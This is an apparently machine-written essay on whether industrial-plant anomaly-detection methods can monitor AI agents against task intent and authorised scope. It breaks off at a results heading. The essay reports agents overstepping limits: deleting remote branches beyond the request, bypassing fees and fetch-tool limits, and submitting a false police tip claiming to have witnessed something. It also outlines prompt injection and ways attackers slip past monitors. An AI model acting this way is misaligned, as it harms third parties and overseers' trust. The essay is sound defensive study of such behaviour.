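# Monitoring AI agents against task intent and authorised scope: do methods from industrial plants transfer?

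## Why an action can only be judged in context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A tool call consists of the tool's name and the arguments the model passes to it, such as a shell and the command to run in it. A trace is the ordered record of a run's tool calls and any results that were saved. A monitor is a program or another language model that watches these actions and allows, blocks or reports them.

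In industrial plants, as with AI agents, a harmful action can look exactly like a routine one, and plant engineers faced this problem first. Telling harmful actions from routine ones requires operational context, meaning facts outside the action that determine whether it is proper. Plants have methods for turning such facts into rules that a machine can check. Whether those methods would work for agents depends on how closely an agent's work resembles a plant's.

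Some water treatment plants push water through filters that gradually clog. Every so often, the plant stops filtering and a wash pump drives clean water backwards through the filters to flush out the dirt. Suppose the wash pump starts while the plant is still filtering. The start command has the right format and comes from the controller that always sends it, the pump runs at its usual speed, and the plant's log holds hundreds of identical entries. Only the process phase shows that something is wrong, and the cause could still be a stuck relay, an operator's mistake or an intruder.

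Or suppose that an operator's account logs in to the control system at three in the morning, with the correct password, from a workstation in the control room. This operator often works nights, but according to the roster she is off until Thursday. A thief may have her password, or she may have swapped shifts with a colleague without anyone updating the roster, in which case an alarm would be false. The roster isn't enough to tell which, but it is a reason to telephone and check a login that would otherwise look normal.

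The same puzzle arises with software agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the system most programmers use to keep versions of their code. Local branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete the matching branches.

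Programmers often delete remote branches, and this user had, in a sense, asked for a deletion. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. Nobody could tell this from the command alone, because the problem is how the command relates to the user's earlier request. Looking for malice wouldn't help either. Anthropic classes such cases as "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.

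In another case from the same log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. To judge this action, a monitor would need to know who owned the job, and the conversation does not contain that information. A monitor therefore needs to know both the task intent, which is what the user wants the agent to achieve, and the authorised scope, which is the targets, data and kinds of action that the user or the organisation has permitted for the task.

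*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark from security researchers at dreadnode, covers penetration testing, in which a client has someone attack its systems to find their weak points. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent can reach the objective only by breaking the stated scope. Each task has two versions with the same environment, objective and check for success, but only one includes a scope, written in ordinary language. The same intrusion therefore counts as skill in the version without a scope and as a breach in the version with one. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 percentage points on raw capability and by 35.6 points on keeping to the scope. The difference between those margins suggests that keeping to the scope is distinct from raw capability, though two models and 30 tasks are too few to establish a trend.

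### What Claude did on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts cases from the company's own testing and internal use into four groups. In the first, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the second, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should have held back. In the third, it got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In the fourth, it used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

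Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the flawed server belonged to a university and that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which such incidents occurred, so nobody outside the company can tell how rare the behaviour is.

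The case with the most public detail is a false police tip. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running Claude Haiku 4.5 on a task described as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and invited the police to make contact, 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam.

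Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October. The department, which had not known about it until then, called the delay "unacceptable". Rijo writes that most of the published cases came from a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later widened to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. The company says the tools blocked every case in its report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next odd action may be of a different kind.

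A monitor that read only the submission would have found a polite message in a form meant for such messages. Checking it against the model's instructions would not have helped much either. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but, as 102.5 The Bone reports, it had not ruled out forms. A false lead in a murder case is arguably destructive, but a program that compared the call with the list of prohibitions would be unlikely to classify it that way. The tip was wrong because the model had witnessed nothing, which the tool call does not show.

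Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes the unpaid database query well, but it seems to fit the police tip poorly, since the instructions had not ruled out submitting forms.

### Three ways to detect trouble

Security engineers can build a monitor around known bad patterns, a learned model of normal behaviour or a stated specification. These approaches differ in where they take context into account.

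A monitor of known bad patterns works like a virus scanner, comparing each event with a list of patterns that have signalled trouble before. It is quick and its alarms are easy to explain, but it takes little account of context. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete a file. A filter based on the command alone can't block the destruction of data without also blocking legitimate clean-up. The wash pump and the night login would match nothing on a list of known bad patterns, because neither event is bad in itself.

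Learned normality works from records. Engineers collect data from a period of normal operation, fit a description to it and raise an alarm when later behaviour departs from that description. Much depends on what they recorded. A description of the pump alone would accept the mistimed start, since the pump has started many times before. A description that covers the pump together with the process phase can contain an invariant, a condition that should hold whenever the system works normally:

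wash pump running ⇒ process phase = washing

The mistimed start breaks this rule at once. A mechanic who runs the pump for a minute to test a new bearing would also break it if the records contain no such test. A rule drawn from records can also describe a pattern that arose only by coincidence in the weeks when someone collected them.

In specification-based detection, the monitor raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a stated description of what is allowed. The description might come from a design document, an operating manual or a roster, and for an agent it might come from the task. It can include the same pump invariant, because an invariant is a rule that people can derive from either data or documents. A document also gives a reason for the rule, so backwashing a filter that is in service is wrong whether or not it has ever happened. But a specification covers only what its writers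 thought of, and the form on the police website was a case they had not covered.

In the branch deletion case, a list of bad patterns would have to either always forbid deleting remote branches or always allow it. A monitor trained on the activity of a team that deletes old branches from its server every Friday would probably allow the command. A specification such as "delete remote branches only if the user has named them" would block it, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand.

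### A definition of contextual security

Siu and colleagues have tried to say exactly which facts a verdict on an agent's action depends on. They define the execution context at a given step as a tuple, which (leaving out the time indices) reads

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr is the trace up to that point, M is the memory the agent keeps between tasks, and E is the state of the external systems it works on. S is the set of authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user. G is a graph of permissions, which links user A to A's calendar but not to B's. An action is contextually secure with respect to C if and only if four properties all hold. Under this definition, the same action can be secure in one context and insecure in another.

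In the framework, the language model picks its next action based on p, Tr and M. Its inputs do not include the permission graph or the set of authenticated sources unless someone has copied them into the prompt or the memory. An agent can therefore lack facts that determine whether its action is proper, and a monitor with access to those facts can be useful even when the agent is the more capable model.

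Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, phrase the four properties as questions to answer at every step. The first is who issued the instruction and whether they had the authority to. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence, supposedly from an administrator, telling the agent to delete its stored summaries. The page has no authority to order that deletion, although the user does. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. The second question is whether the objective is sanctioned. A support agent that sets out to learn why one customer cannot log in, and ends up rewriting the password rules for other people in the organisation, has taken on an objective that nobody gave it.

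The next question is whether this particular action serves the objective. An agent told to free up storage space is still pursuing its task when it deletes the production database, but the task does not authorise that step. The last question is whether the agent shares data only where it is permitted to. Suppose a legal research agent helps an attorney on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed, then on Friday mentions the witness's name to an attorney on another case. The leak looks like helpfulness to anyone who sees only Friday's session.

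A monitor has to apply all four tests together. If an injected instruction has already replaced the agent's objective, each later action may serve the new objective perfectly and pass the third test. The branch deletion passes on source and objective, and if it fails, it is because the action went beyond what the request authorised. The police tip belongs in the same category but fits less well, because the tests centre on what users and deployers have authorised, and the police department, which had the most cause to complain, was neither a user nor a deployer.

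To show that content alone cannot determine whether an action is an attack, one of Siu and colleagues went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions, and reportedly found an innocent setting for each. Adding an outsider to a software project as its owner is an attack in the benchmark, but it could also be part of bringing in a new technical lead. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application. These examples are enough to rule out a perfect filter on content, but they do not measure how often the innocent reading is the true one. If companies rarely have good reasons to email passport details to outsiders, the content of such a message is still useful evidence.

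The definition also leaves a difficult problem unsolved, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. To check the four properties, a monitor must establish which input led to an action, where that input came from and what objective the action serves. Siu and colleagues represent these abilities as "oracle functions", idealised components that may have no perfect implementation because the answers lie inside a neural network and must be inferred.

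Plant engineers start from a better position, with much of their context already available as a phase signal, a roster or a piping diagram. Most of this context has some counterpart in an agent's environment, but physics does not. The level in a tank rises only if more water flows in than out, so a monitor can check one sensor against the others, and no intruder can change the physical law that connects them. An agent's environment has regularities too, but people made them and can change them. One command may empty a database, and a monitor has no conserved quantity with which to check the text of a police tip against actual events.

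| Plant context | Agent context | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Process phase, such as filtering or washing | Stage of the task | Partial: a plant signals its phase, while a monitor often has to infer an agent's stage |
| Shift roster | Delegated authority: who asked, and what they may ask for | Fairly close where someone has recorded the delegation |
| Piping: what connects to what | Permissions: which accounts, files and services the agent can reach | Close, though permissions change more easily than pipes |
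| Physics, such as the balance of flows into and out of a tank | Environment: the state of files, servers and websites | No close match |

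## How industrial plants turn context into detection rules

Engineers can get a rule such as "the wash pump runs only during washing" from a plant's records or from its documents. Records can reveal regular behaviour that nobody wrote down. Documents may describe the plant as it was designed rather than as it now runs. *ARTINALI* (Aliabadi, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) calls deriving such rules, known as invariants, "tedious and error-prone", and researchers have tried to automate it using both records and documents.

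Many of them test their methods on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes it as cleaning five gallons of water a minute in six stages, the last of which is backwashing. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks.

### From a log to a rule

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, presented a method for generating rules for industrial control systems, the networks of computers and controllers that run industrial plants. Ike, Landen and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time*, later tested it against their own system. By their account, the method turns sensor readings into predicates, which are true-or-false statements. It then mines rules that connect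 these predicates with the states of the actuators, the pumps, valves and other equipment that act on the process. If an actuator's state breaks a rule, the monitor treats this as an anomaly.

A common tool for this is association-rule mining. Hudani, Haseeb and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid*, applied it to EPIC, a power-grid testbed. They began by turning readings into predicates. A voltage became a statement about whether it lay within 5% of its normal value, and a circuit breaker's status code became open, closed or tripped. A program then searched the log for sets of predicates that were often true in the same row, split each set into possible rules of the form X ⇒ Y, and scored the rules on three measures:

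support(X ⇒ Y) = rows in which X and Y are both true ÷ all rows

confidence(X ⇒ Y) = rows in which X and Y are both true ÷ rows in which X is true

lift(X ⇒ Y) = confidence(X ⇒ Y) ÷ share of all rows in which Y is true

The engineer sets minimum values for support and confidence, and the program discards every rule that falls below either. A monitor then checks each new row and raises an alarm whenever X is true and Y is false.

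Suppose a water plant's log has 1,000 rows, one for each minute. The plant is washing in 52 rows, and the wash pump is on in 50 of those 52 and in no others. For the rule "pump on ⇒ washing", support is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 and confidence is 50 ÷ 50 = 1.0. Lift is 1.0 ÷ 0.052, or about 19, so washing is about 19 times as common when the pump is on as in the whole log.

The reverse rule, "washing ⇒ pump on", has the same support and lift, but its confidence is only 50 ÷ 52, or 0.96, perhaps because the valves take a moment to move before the pump starts. A monitor using this rule would raise a false alarm in two of the 52 washing minutes.

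If a wash takes about ten minutes, fifty rows without an exception come from only five washes. At the usual 95% level, five proper starts are statistically compatible with a pump that makes up to 45% of its starts outside washing. An engineer would reject that figure as implausible because she knows what the pump is for, but the log doesn't record its purpose.

The mechanic then tests a new bearing by running the pump for one minute while the plant is filtering. With that minute included, the pump is on in 51 rows, and in one of them the plant isn't washing, so the rule's confidence drops to 50 ÷ 51, or 0.98. If the engineer requires a confidence of 1.0, the program discards the rule, and the plant loses its protection against a mistimed start. If she accepts 0.95, the program keeps the rule, but it will raise a false alarm at every future test.

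A better repair is to add a field to the log that shows whether a work order is open for the pump:

pump on and no open work order ⇒ washing

| Log and rule | Rows where the rule applies | Rows where it holds | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log: pump on ⇒ washing | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 19.2 |
| With the test: pump on ⇒ washing | 51 | 50 | 0.98 | 18.9 |
| With the test and the new field: pump on and no open work order ⇒ washing | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 19.2 |

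The new field removes the false alarm without loosening the rule for ordinary days. But work orders may be in a maintenance database that has no link to the sensor log, so someone has to join the two. An intruder could also start the pump at the wrong time while a work order was open, and the monitor would accept it.

The choice of support threshold can matter even more. Hudani and colleagues required a support of 60% and a confidence of 100%, and their four recordings, of 512 to 863 rows each, still produced more than 100,000 rules. Many of the examples they print are close to tautologies, such as one that amounts to "if this breaker is not closed, it is open", with a lift of 1.003. The threshold keeps lift low because a rule with a confidence of 100% and a support of at least 60% must have a conclusion that is true in at least 60% of all rows, so its lift cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about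 1.7. The pump rule, with its support of 5% and lift of 19, would have been excluded. Lowering the threshold to 5% would include it, along with many other rules that someone would have to check. Hudani and colleagues checked the rules in their paper by hand and planned automated checks on the testbed and on a simulated copy of it.

Predicates also discard detail. If a voltage counts as normal anywhere between 228 and 252 volts, an intruder can move it from one end of that range to the other without changing the predicate's value. Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *INVARLLM* that the true-or-false rules used by Feng and colleagues are coarse enough for attackers to get around.

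### How much error to allow

A numerical invariant avoids the problem by keeping the readings as numbers. For a tank with straight sides, conservation of mass gives

area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

Nijsse and colleagues mine such equations from SWaT's normal records, using readings five seconds apart. They use regression to estimate each tank's change in level from the plant's flow meters, and keep an equation if it explains at least 60% of the variation. They also mine simpler rules that link a pump to a pipe, whose meter should show the pump's usual flow when the pump is running and no flow when it is stopped. The program skips rows in which a pump or valve is switching, because the flow takes a moment to adjust.

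Real readings never fit such an equation exactly. Meters are noisy and water sloshes, so every row has some error r, the difference between the measured value and the predicted one. The monitor needs a tolerance, and Nijsse and colleagues set it from a stretch of clean data that they did not use for the fitting:

tolerance = 1.5 × the 99.9th percentile of |r|

Suppose that in normal running, 99.9% of a tank's errors are below 2 millimetres. The tolerance is then 3 millimetres. The multiplier of 1.5 matters because of the number of rows. At one row every five seconds, a day has 17,280 rows, and a tolerance of exactly 2 millimetres would flag about 17 of them on a normal day, for this one rule. (An operator could also start from the other end, by fixing how many alarms a day the control room will accept and choosing a threshold to match.)

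In one recorded SWaT attack, an intruder lowered a tank's level reading by 1 millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. This produced an error of more than 5 millimetres in each row, which the mined balance detected. But an intruder could falsify the same reading more slowly, by half a millimetre a second. In the example above, this would add only 2.5 millimetres to each row's error, which could stay inside the tolerance, yet after an hour the reading would be wrong by 1.8 metres. A monitor that checks each row separately cannot detect this. It would also need to add up the errors over time.

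Nijsse and colleagues use their rule in federated learning, where several plants train a shared detector without showing one another their data. The rule checks that a plant's training data is physically possible before the plant's contribution counts; they did not build it for live alarms. A batch fails if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. None of 25 batches of honest data failed, and in the worst honest batch from SWaT, 0.51% of rows broke a rule. This is good evidence that the tolerances suit normal running, at least on testbeds.

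Detection rates are less impressive. Five mined invariants caught 12 of the 35 SWaT attacks that Nijsse and colleagues count, and nine invariants caught 20. They also cite an earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. An equation for a tank doesn't help where there is no flow meter, or where an attack changes a reading by less than the usual noise.

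The method can also fail completely. On HAI, a testbed built around a boiler and a steam turbine, the mining program found no links between actuators and flows and only three weak balances, so it accepted every batch, including fabricated ones. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that the method applies only to processes that move water or otherwise conserve mass. This seriously limits its use on software.

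### Rules about order and timing

When Nijsse and colleagues cut genuine records into blocks and shuffled them, fewer than 0.4% of the rows broke a rule, and the shuffled data passed because each row was still physically possible and only the order was wrong. A plant that runs in steps also needs rules about order, such as that the wash pump never starts before the filter's inlet valve has closed.

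*Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* presents a way to mine such rules from traces of sensor and actuator events. The method infers temporal safety properties, which state that some event must never happen before, after or without another, and turns each one into a small monitor that reports violations. Mining sequences produces even more candidate properties than mining single rows, so the method needs filters to reduce their number.

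BRIDGE, a system by Ike and colleagues, monitors the supervisory computers from which operators control a plant. If the control program always reads the state of valve A just before it sends a command to valve B, BRIDGE records that B depends on A. It then measures how long the program normally waits between commands to the two valves, how many commands arrive in a burst, and what share of all commands each device receives.

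One of the attacks used to test BRIDGE follows the reported 2021 intrusion at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in which someone used the operators' software to raise the dose of sodium hydroxide. The attacker sets the dosing tank to fill aggressively, which overshoots the target at first, and then opens the valve to the water supply. The commands and their order are normal, but BRIDGE detects the attack from its timing. The control system usually takes about 70,000 scan cycles (passes through a controller's program) to correct the overshoot before the supply valve opens, and the attacker waits only 19,000.

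A more careful version of the attack evaded the timing rule by waiting the full time and kept the tank too full by raising the fill setting in small steps. BRIDGE still detected it by frequency, because 18 of the 24 commands were adjustments, or 75% compared with the normal 25%. Evading the timing rule made the attacker's command frequency abnormal, which is a good argument for monitoring several regularities at once. However, this is only one scenario, and an attacker who knew all three measurements might do better.

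### Deriving rules from documents

Specification-based detection was used on computer programs well before anyone applied it to plants. In *Execution monitoring of security-critical programs in distributed systems*, Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997) specified what 15 "setuid root" programs in Unix were supposed to do, and scanned the computer's audit trail, its log of operations, for any other behaviour. A setuid root program runs with the administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts it, so a flaw in one can give an intruder control of the whole machine.

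UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that detecting known kinds of misuse requires knowing the vulnerabilities first, and that these are often subtle and very hard to find. Specifying what a program should do avoids the need for that knowledge. If a program exists to change passwords, it is suspicious when it tries to open a network connection, whatever trick caused it to do so. Ko and colleagues could therefore detect attacks on flaws that nobody had yet discovered, but they had to write a specification for each program by hand.

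In *Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems*, Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2016) aimed to remove most of that work. They chose building automation, the networks that run heating, ventilation, lighting and room monitoring, because its manufacturers already publish the information needed for monitoring. Many of these networks use the BACnet protocol, whose standard requires every device to have a statement of the functions it supports. Operators also keep configuration files that give the permitted range of individual values, such as 0 to 100 for a particular setting on one controller.

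Their program monitors network traffic to identify each device by make and model. It then searches the web for the manufacturer's statement for each device, and the operator's files for the device's configuration. Finally, it fills in three rule templates, which specify the types of data a device may hold, the values those data may take, and the operations other devices may perform on them. At the University of Twente and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the program identified 445 of 453 devices within a few hours and found statements for 442 of those. It generated several hundred rules automatically.

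Caselli and colleagues then ran the rules on more than two months of real traffic. They got 237 distinct alerts, 226 at Twente and 11 at Berkeley, where they could see only part of the network. They found no sign of an attack. All but three of the alerts concerned properties, a device's individual data fields. Many arose because a computer had requested a field that the device did not have. Two of the other three came from Siemens controllers that responded to requests about an undocumented object, which turned out to be the manufacturer's private channel for monitoring its equipment. Twente's operators knew that manufacturers had access but not that these controllers had such a function. The last alert came from a write to a field documented as read-only. The controller accepted the change, and the operators traced it to a colleague's mistake during configuration.

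Caselli and colleagues count zero false positives, since every alert pointed to a real mismatch with the documents or a real mistake. That is fair on their definition, but none of the 237 alerts came from an intruder. The researchers also say that asking for a missing field does not necessarily violate the specification. The operators evidently found the alerts useful, because Twente asked to keep the system running. Because the data contained no attacks, the study cannot show what share of attacks such rules would catch.

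These rules would also miss the mistimed wash pump. A manufacturer's statement lists what a controller can do, including starting a pump, but not when it should do it. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot catch an attack that stays within the documented limits. Rules that account for the process phase would require a document describing the process, and operators can be reluctant to share such files. Twente released ten configuration files, calling the rest too sensitive, and Berkeley released none. As a result, the system had few rules about permitted values, and those rules never raised an alert.

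Documents can also differ from how a plant runs. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer and Jilani, 2022) mentions a water tank with a manufacturer's limit of 1,100 litres. The plant's controllers used the same limit, but the sensor records showed that the tank never held more than 900 litres. A rule based on the specification would accept 1,000 litres, while one based on the records would flag it. Which rule is better depends on why the operators stop at 900, and neither the specification nor the records give the reason.

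### Language models that read the manual

A process description is usually a long PDF with diagrams and tables. Language models can handle this format, unlike the templates of Caselli and colleagues. INVARLLM, a system by Abshari and colleagues, uses language models to propose invariants from a plant's documents and then tests them against the plant's records.

The prompt leads the model through the document in stages. The model lists every device and its labels, summarises each process, and groups the readings that some physical relationship ought to connect. For each group it writes an equation, citing the page or diagram that supports it, and checks that the units agree. It leaves the coefficients as letters. For SWaT's first tank, one proposal was

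rate of change of level = c₁ × flow at meter 101 + c₂ × flow at meter 201

Five language models proposed 80 distinct invariants for SWaT between them. The models are not given the plant's data at this stage, so some proposals are wrong. INVARLLM scores each invariant by how strongly its two sides depend on each other in the plant's records, divides the scores into a high and a low cluster, and keeps the invariants in the high cluster. It kept 38 of the 80 for SWaT and 12 of 74 for WADI, a water distribution testbed.

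This filter has a weakness similar to that of the support threshold. One of the rejected SWaT proposals linked a flow meter to a pump in the sixth stage, which handles backwashing. It seems physically reasonable that the flow would depend on the pump, but the proposal scored 0.12, against a cut-off of about 0.38. The reason may be that the pump seldom runs, which leaves little data for a statistical test. If so, the filter rejected a sound rule from the documents because the records were too sparse, which is the kind of case where documents should help most.

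To detect attacks, INVARLLM repeatedly fits each surviving equation to a moving window of at least ten minutes of recent data. Slow changes, such as a pump wearing out, only shift the coefficients. When a sudden change occurs, such as an intruder freezing a flow meter, no single set of coefficients fits the data from both before and after it, so the error jumps and the monitor raises an alarm.

Abshari and colleagues report that the monitor caught 29 of SWaT's 36 attacks and 13 of WADI's 15 with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms depends on their counting method, which treats each unbroken stretch of alarm as one episode and counts it as correct if it overlaps an attack at any point. SWaT had 22 episodes, lasting 21 minutes on average, and all of them overlapped an attack. Counted second by second, however, only 11,993 of the 28,192 seconds flagged fell within an attack, a precision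 of 42.5%. The false positive rate was 4.1%.

Abshari and colleagues reasonably explain that most of the false seconds come straight after an attack, while the window still contains tampered data, so an operator would see one alarm that took a while to stop. Episodes are therefore the better unit for an operator who has to investigate each alarm, but seconds matter for a monitor that blocks actions automatically, because it would keep blocking legitimate commands after the attack had ended. The 29 attacks also can't safely be compared with the 12 or 20 of Nijsse and colleagues, who count an attack only if more than 1% of its rows break a rule.

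### How noisy mined rules are

Ike and colleagues tried to measure how many mined rules are spurious or incomplete. They randomly disturbed the valves of a water process in three settings, with 100 trials each, and compared mined invariants with BRIDGE's constraints. Their measure, the noise ratio, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of rules.

| Setting | Mined invariants: rules | False alarms | Noise ratio | BRIDGE constraints: rules | False alarms | Noise ratio |
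|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 5 volts | 41 | 17 | 41.4% | 33 | 5 | 15.1% |
| Level at 1 volt | 62 | 19 | 30.6% | 52 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Level at 10 volts | 29 | 12 | 41.3% | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |

The noise ratio is an odd measure because adding rules that never fire improves it. Mined invariants have their best ratio in the setting where they raised the most false alarms, because that setting had the most rules. The raw counts are more convincing. Mined invariants raised at least three times as many false alarms as BRIDGE in every setting, and they also missed more of the disturbances.

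In a broader test with 120 attacks and 268 harmless cases, the method of Feng and colleagues caught 89 attacks and raised 17 false alarms, while BRIDGE caught 118 attacks and raised one false alarm. Ike and colleagues give the older method's false positives as 16%, which is the share of its 106 alarms that were false. The false positive rate is usually defined as the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which here is 6.3%.

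These results call for some caution because they come from a rival. Ike and colleagues recreated the older method with an open-source tool and ran it on data from 11 processes that do not include SWaT. BRIDGE also had commands from the supervisory computers, while the older method uses only process data. That advantage may account for much of the gap, and it supports the case for context. In the dosing example, the mined rules raised an alarm as soon as the fill setting went up. A high setting is harmless while the tank is filling, because the control system corrects the overshoot, and becomes dangerous only if the supply valve opens too early.

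### When the current context matches nothing

All these monitors will eventually encounter a situation that neither the records nor the documents cover. Most either treat it as a violation or let it through. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a third result, "ambiguous".

The digital twin here is a library of how each sensor behaves in each context, which is lighter than the detailed plant simulation the term normally means. A context is the combined state of all the actuators at a given moment. For every context in the normal records, the program sorts 30-reading windows into clusters and stores the usual range of 13 features, such as the average, the slope and the number of sudden drops. It treats a new window as normal if it fits one of the stored ranges, and may also accept one that lies only slightly outside.

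If the records do not contain the current combination, the twin looks up each actuator separately, for example checking how the sensor behaves when one particular valve is open. If that gives no confident match, the twin marks the case as ambiguous. The case then goes to a language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than to the plant's operators. The model compares the current window with short descriptions of the expected behaviour and decides whether it is normal.

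On SWaT, the twin had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 83.1%. On WADI, precision was 89.7% but recall was only 43.1%. Woo and colleagues attribute the low recall to over-fragmented contexts. SWaT's 18 actuators could produce more than 260,000 combinations even if each had just two states, and WADI has 35 actuators. The more finely the program divides the records, the fewer normal examples each context has and the less reliable its ranges become. Adding context to a rule therefore requires more data, which wasn't apparent in the work-order example because it added just one field.

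The results on HAI are more hopeful. The physical equations of Nijsse and colleagues could be applied to almost nothing on that testbed, yet the twin reached a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 61.8%. A monitor can evidently rely on regular behaviour even where no simple conservation law can be used, provided the plant repeats its behaviour often enough to fill the library.

An "ambiguous" label might not distinguish the mechanic's test of the wash pump from an intrusion. Running the pump while the filter valves are set for filtering would be a new combination, and the twin might well mark it as ambiguous whether a mechanic or an intruder had started the pump. Woo and colleagues give the language model the actuator states and the expected sensor patterns, which could be identical in the two cases. The work order would distinguish them, but it is not among the model's inputs.

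## The case for learning an agent's rules from its past runs

A company that uses an agent for one job soon has thousands of traces of that job done properly. Some researchers propose mining those traces for rules, much as plant engineers mine sensor logs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach and presents a working system based on it.

Writing a thorough set of rules in advance takes a great deal of work, and attackers keep finding methods that no rule covers. Anthropic's list of prohibitions for the model that sent the false police tip, for example, did not mention forms. Traces of past runs include whatever the agent has done, so they can yield rules that nobody would have thought to write.

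The argument also depends on agents behaving similarly from run to run. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Agent-Sentry* that companies usually build an agent for a specific use, and that in practice it uses only a few of the possible sequences of its tools. For example, an email agent can forward a message and then delete it. Users seldom ask for this, but an attacker could use it to steal a message and hide the theft.

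TraceAegis also has a practical advantage, because it doesn't need an agent's full prompts or reasoning, which companies often can't see. A gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, can log every tool call with its inputs, result and place in the order.

### How TraceAegis builds its rules

The main example is a clinic's triage agent. It looks up the symptom keywords that the clinic's system accepts, sends the patient's symptoms to a tool that recommends departments, and fetches a visit checklist from each recommended department. The clinic has 18 departments, each with its own tool. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress could produce either of these normal traces:

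keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry

keywords → recommendation → psychiatry → orthopaedics

A monitor that stored whole sequences would need an example of every order of every combination. Visits to three departments alone can produce 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 sequences. TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level. A tool's starting level is its earliest position in any normal trace, so the keyword tool starts at level 1 and the recommendation tool at level 2. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in one of the two traces, so both start at level 3. The program then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. It treats tools on the same level as independent, so their order doesn't matter.

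Next, the program splits each trace into execution units, which are chains with one tool from each level. Both traces above give the same two units:

keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics

keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

The 4,896 possible three-department visits therefore reduce to 18 units. A language model reads each unit with its inputs and results, and extracts the action together with its preconditions, the facts that led to it. If a patient with a painful knee went to orthopaedics, the model extracts

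{knee pain} → refer to orthopaedics

Another trace might give the same referral for arm pain. The program groups the rules that come from the same sequence of tools, and the model merges each group into a general rule:

{knee pain, arm pain} → refer to orthopaedics

This resembles the plant invariant that ties the wash pump to the washing phase, except that a symptom replaces the phase. But nobody sets a minimum support or confidence, as an engineer would in association-rule mining. The merging prompt only tells the model to keep the conditions that appear in most instances and remove outliers. A model that followed this literally would discard uncommon symptoms, causing false alarms for patients who have them.

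TraceAegis checks a new run for order first and meaning second. It splits the run into units and looks each one up. If the agent calls orthopaedics before it has looked up any keywords, the unit is new, so TraceAegis flags the run. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rules. This second check catches a run that follows a familiar order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

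The second check is lenient because patients and tools word things differently. One similar condition at each step is enough for a match, and the prompt tells the model to tolerate extra or missing items. Suppose a patient reports knee pain and chest pain, and the agent sends her only to orthopaedics. The run would probably pass, because the knee pain satisfies the rule and no rule requires a visit to cardiology. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about trace-based detection in general, that an omission barely changes the structure of a run because the remaining steps look like ordinary tool use.

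### Results on two test agents

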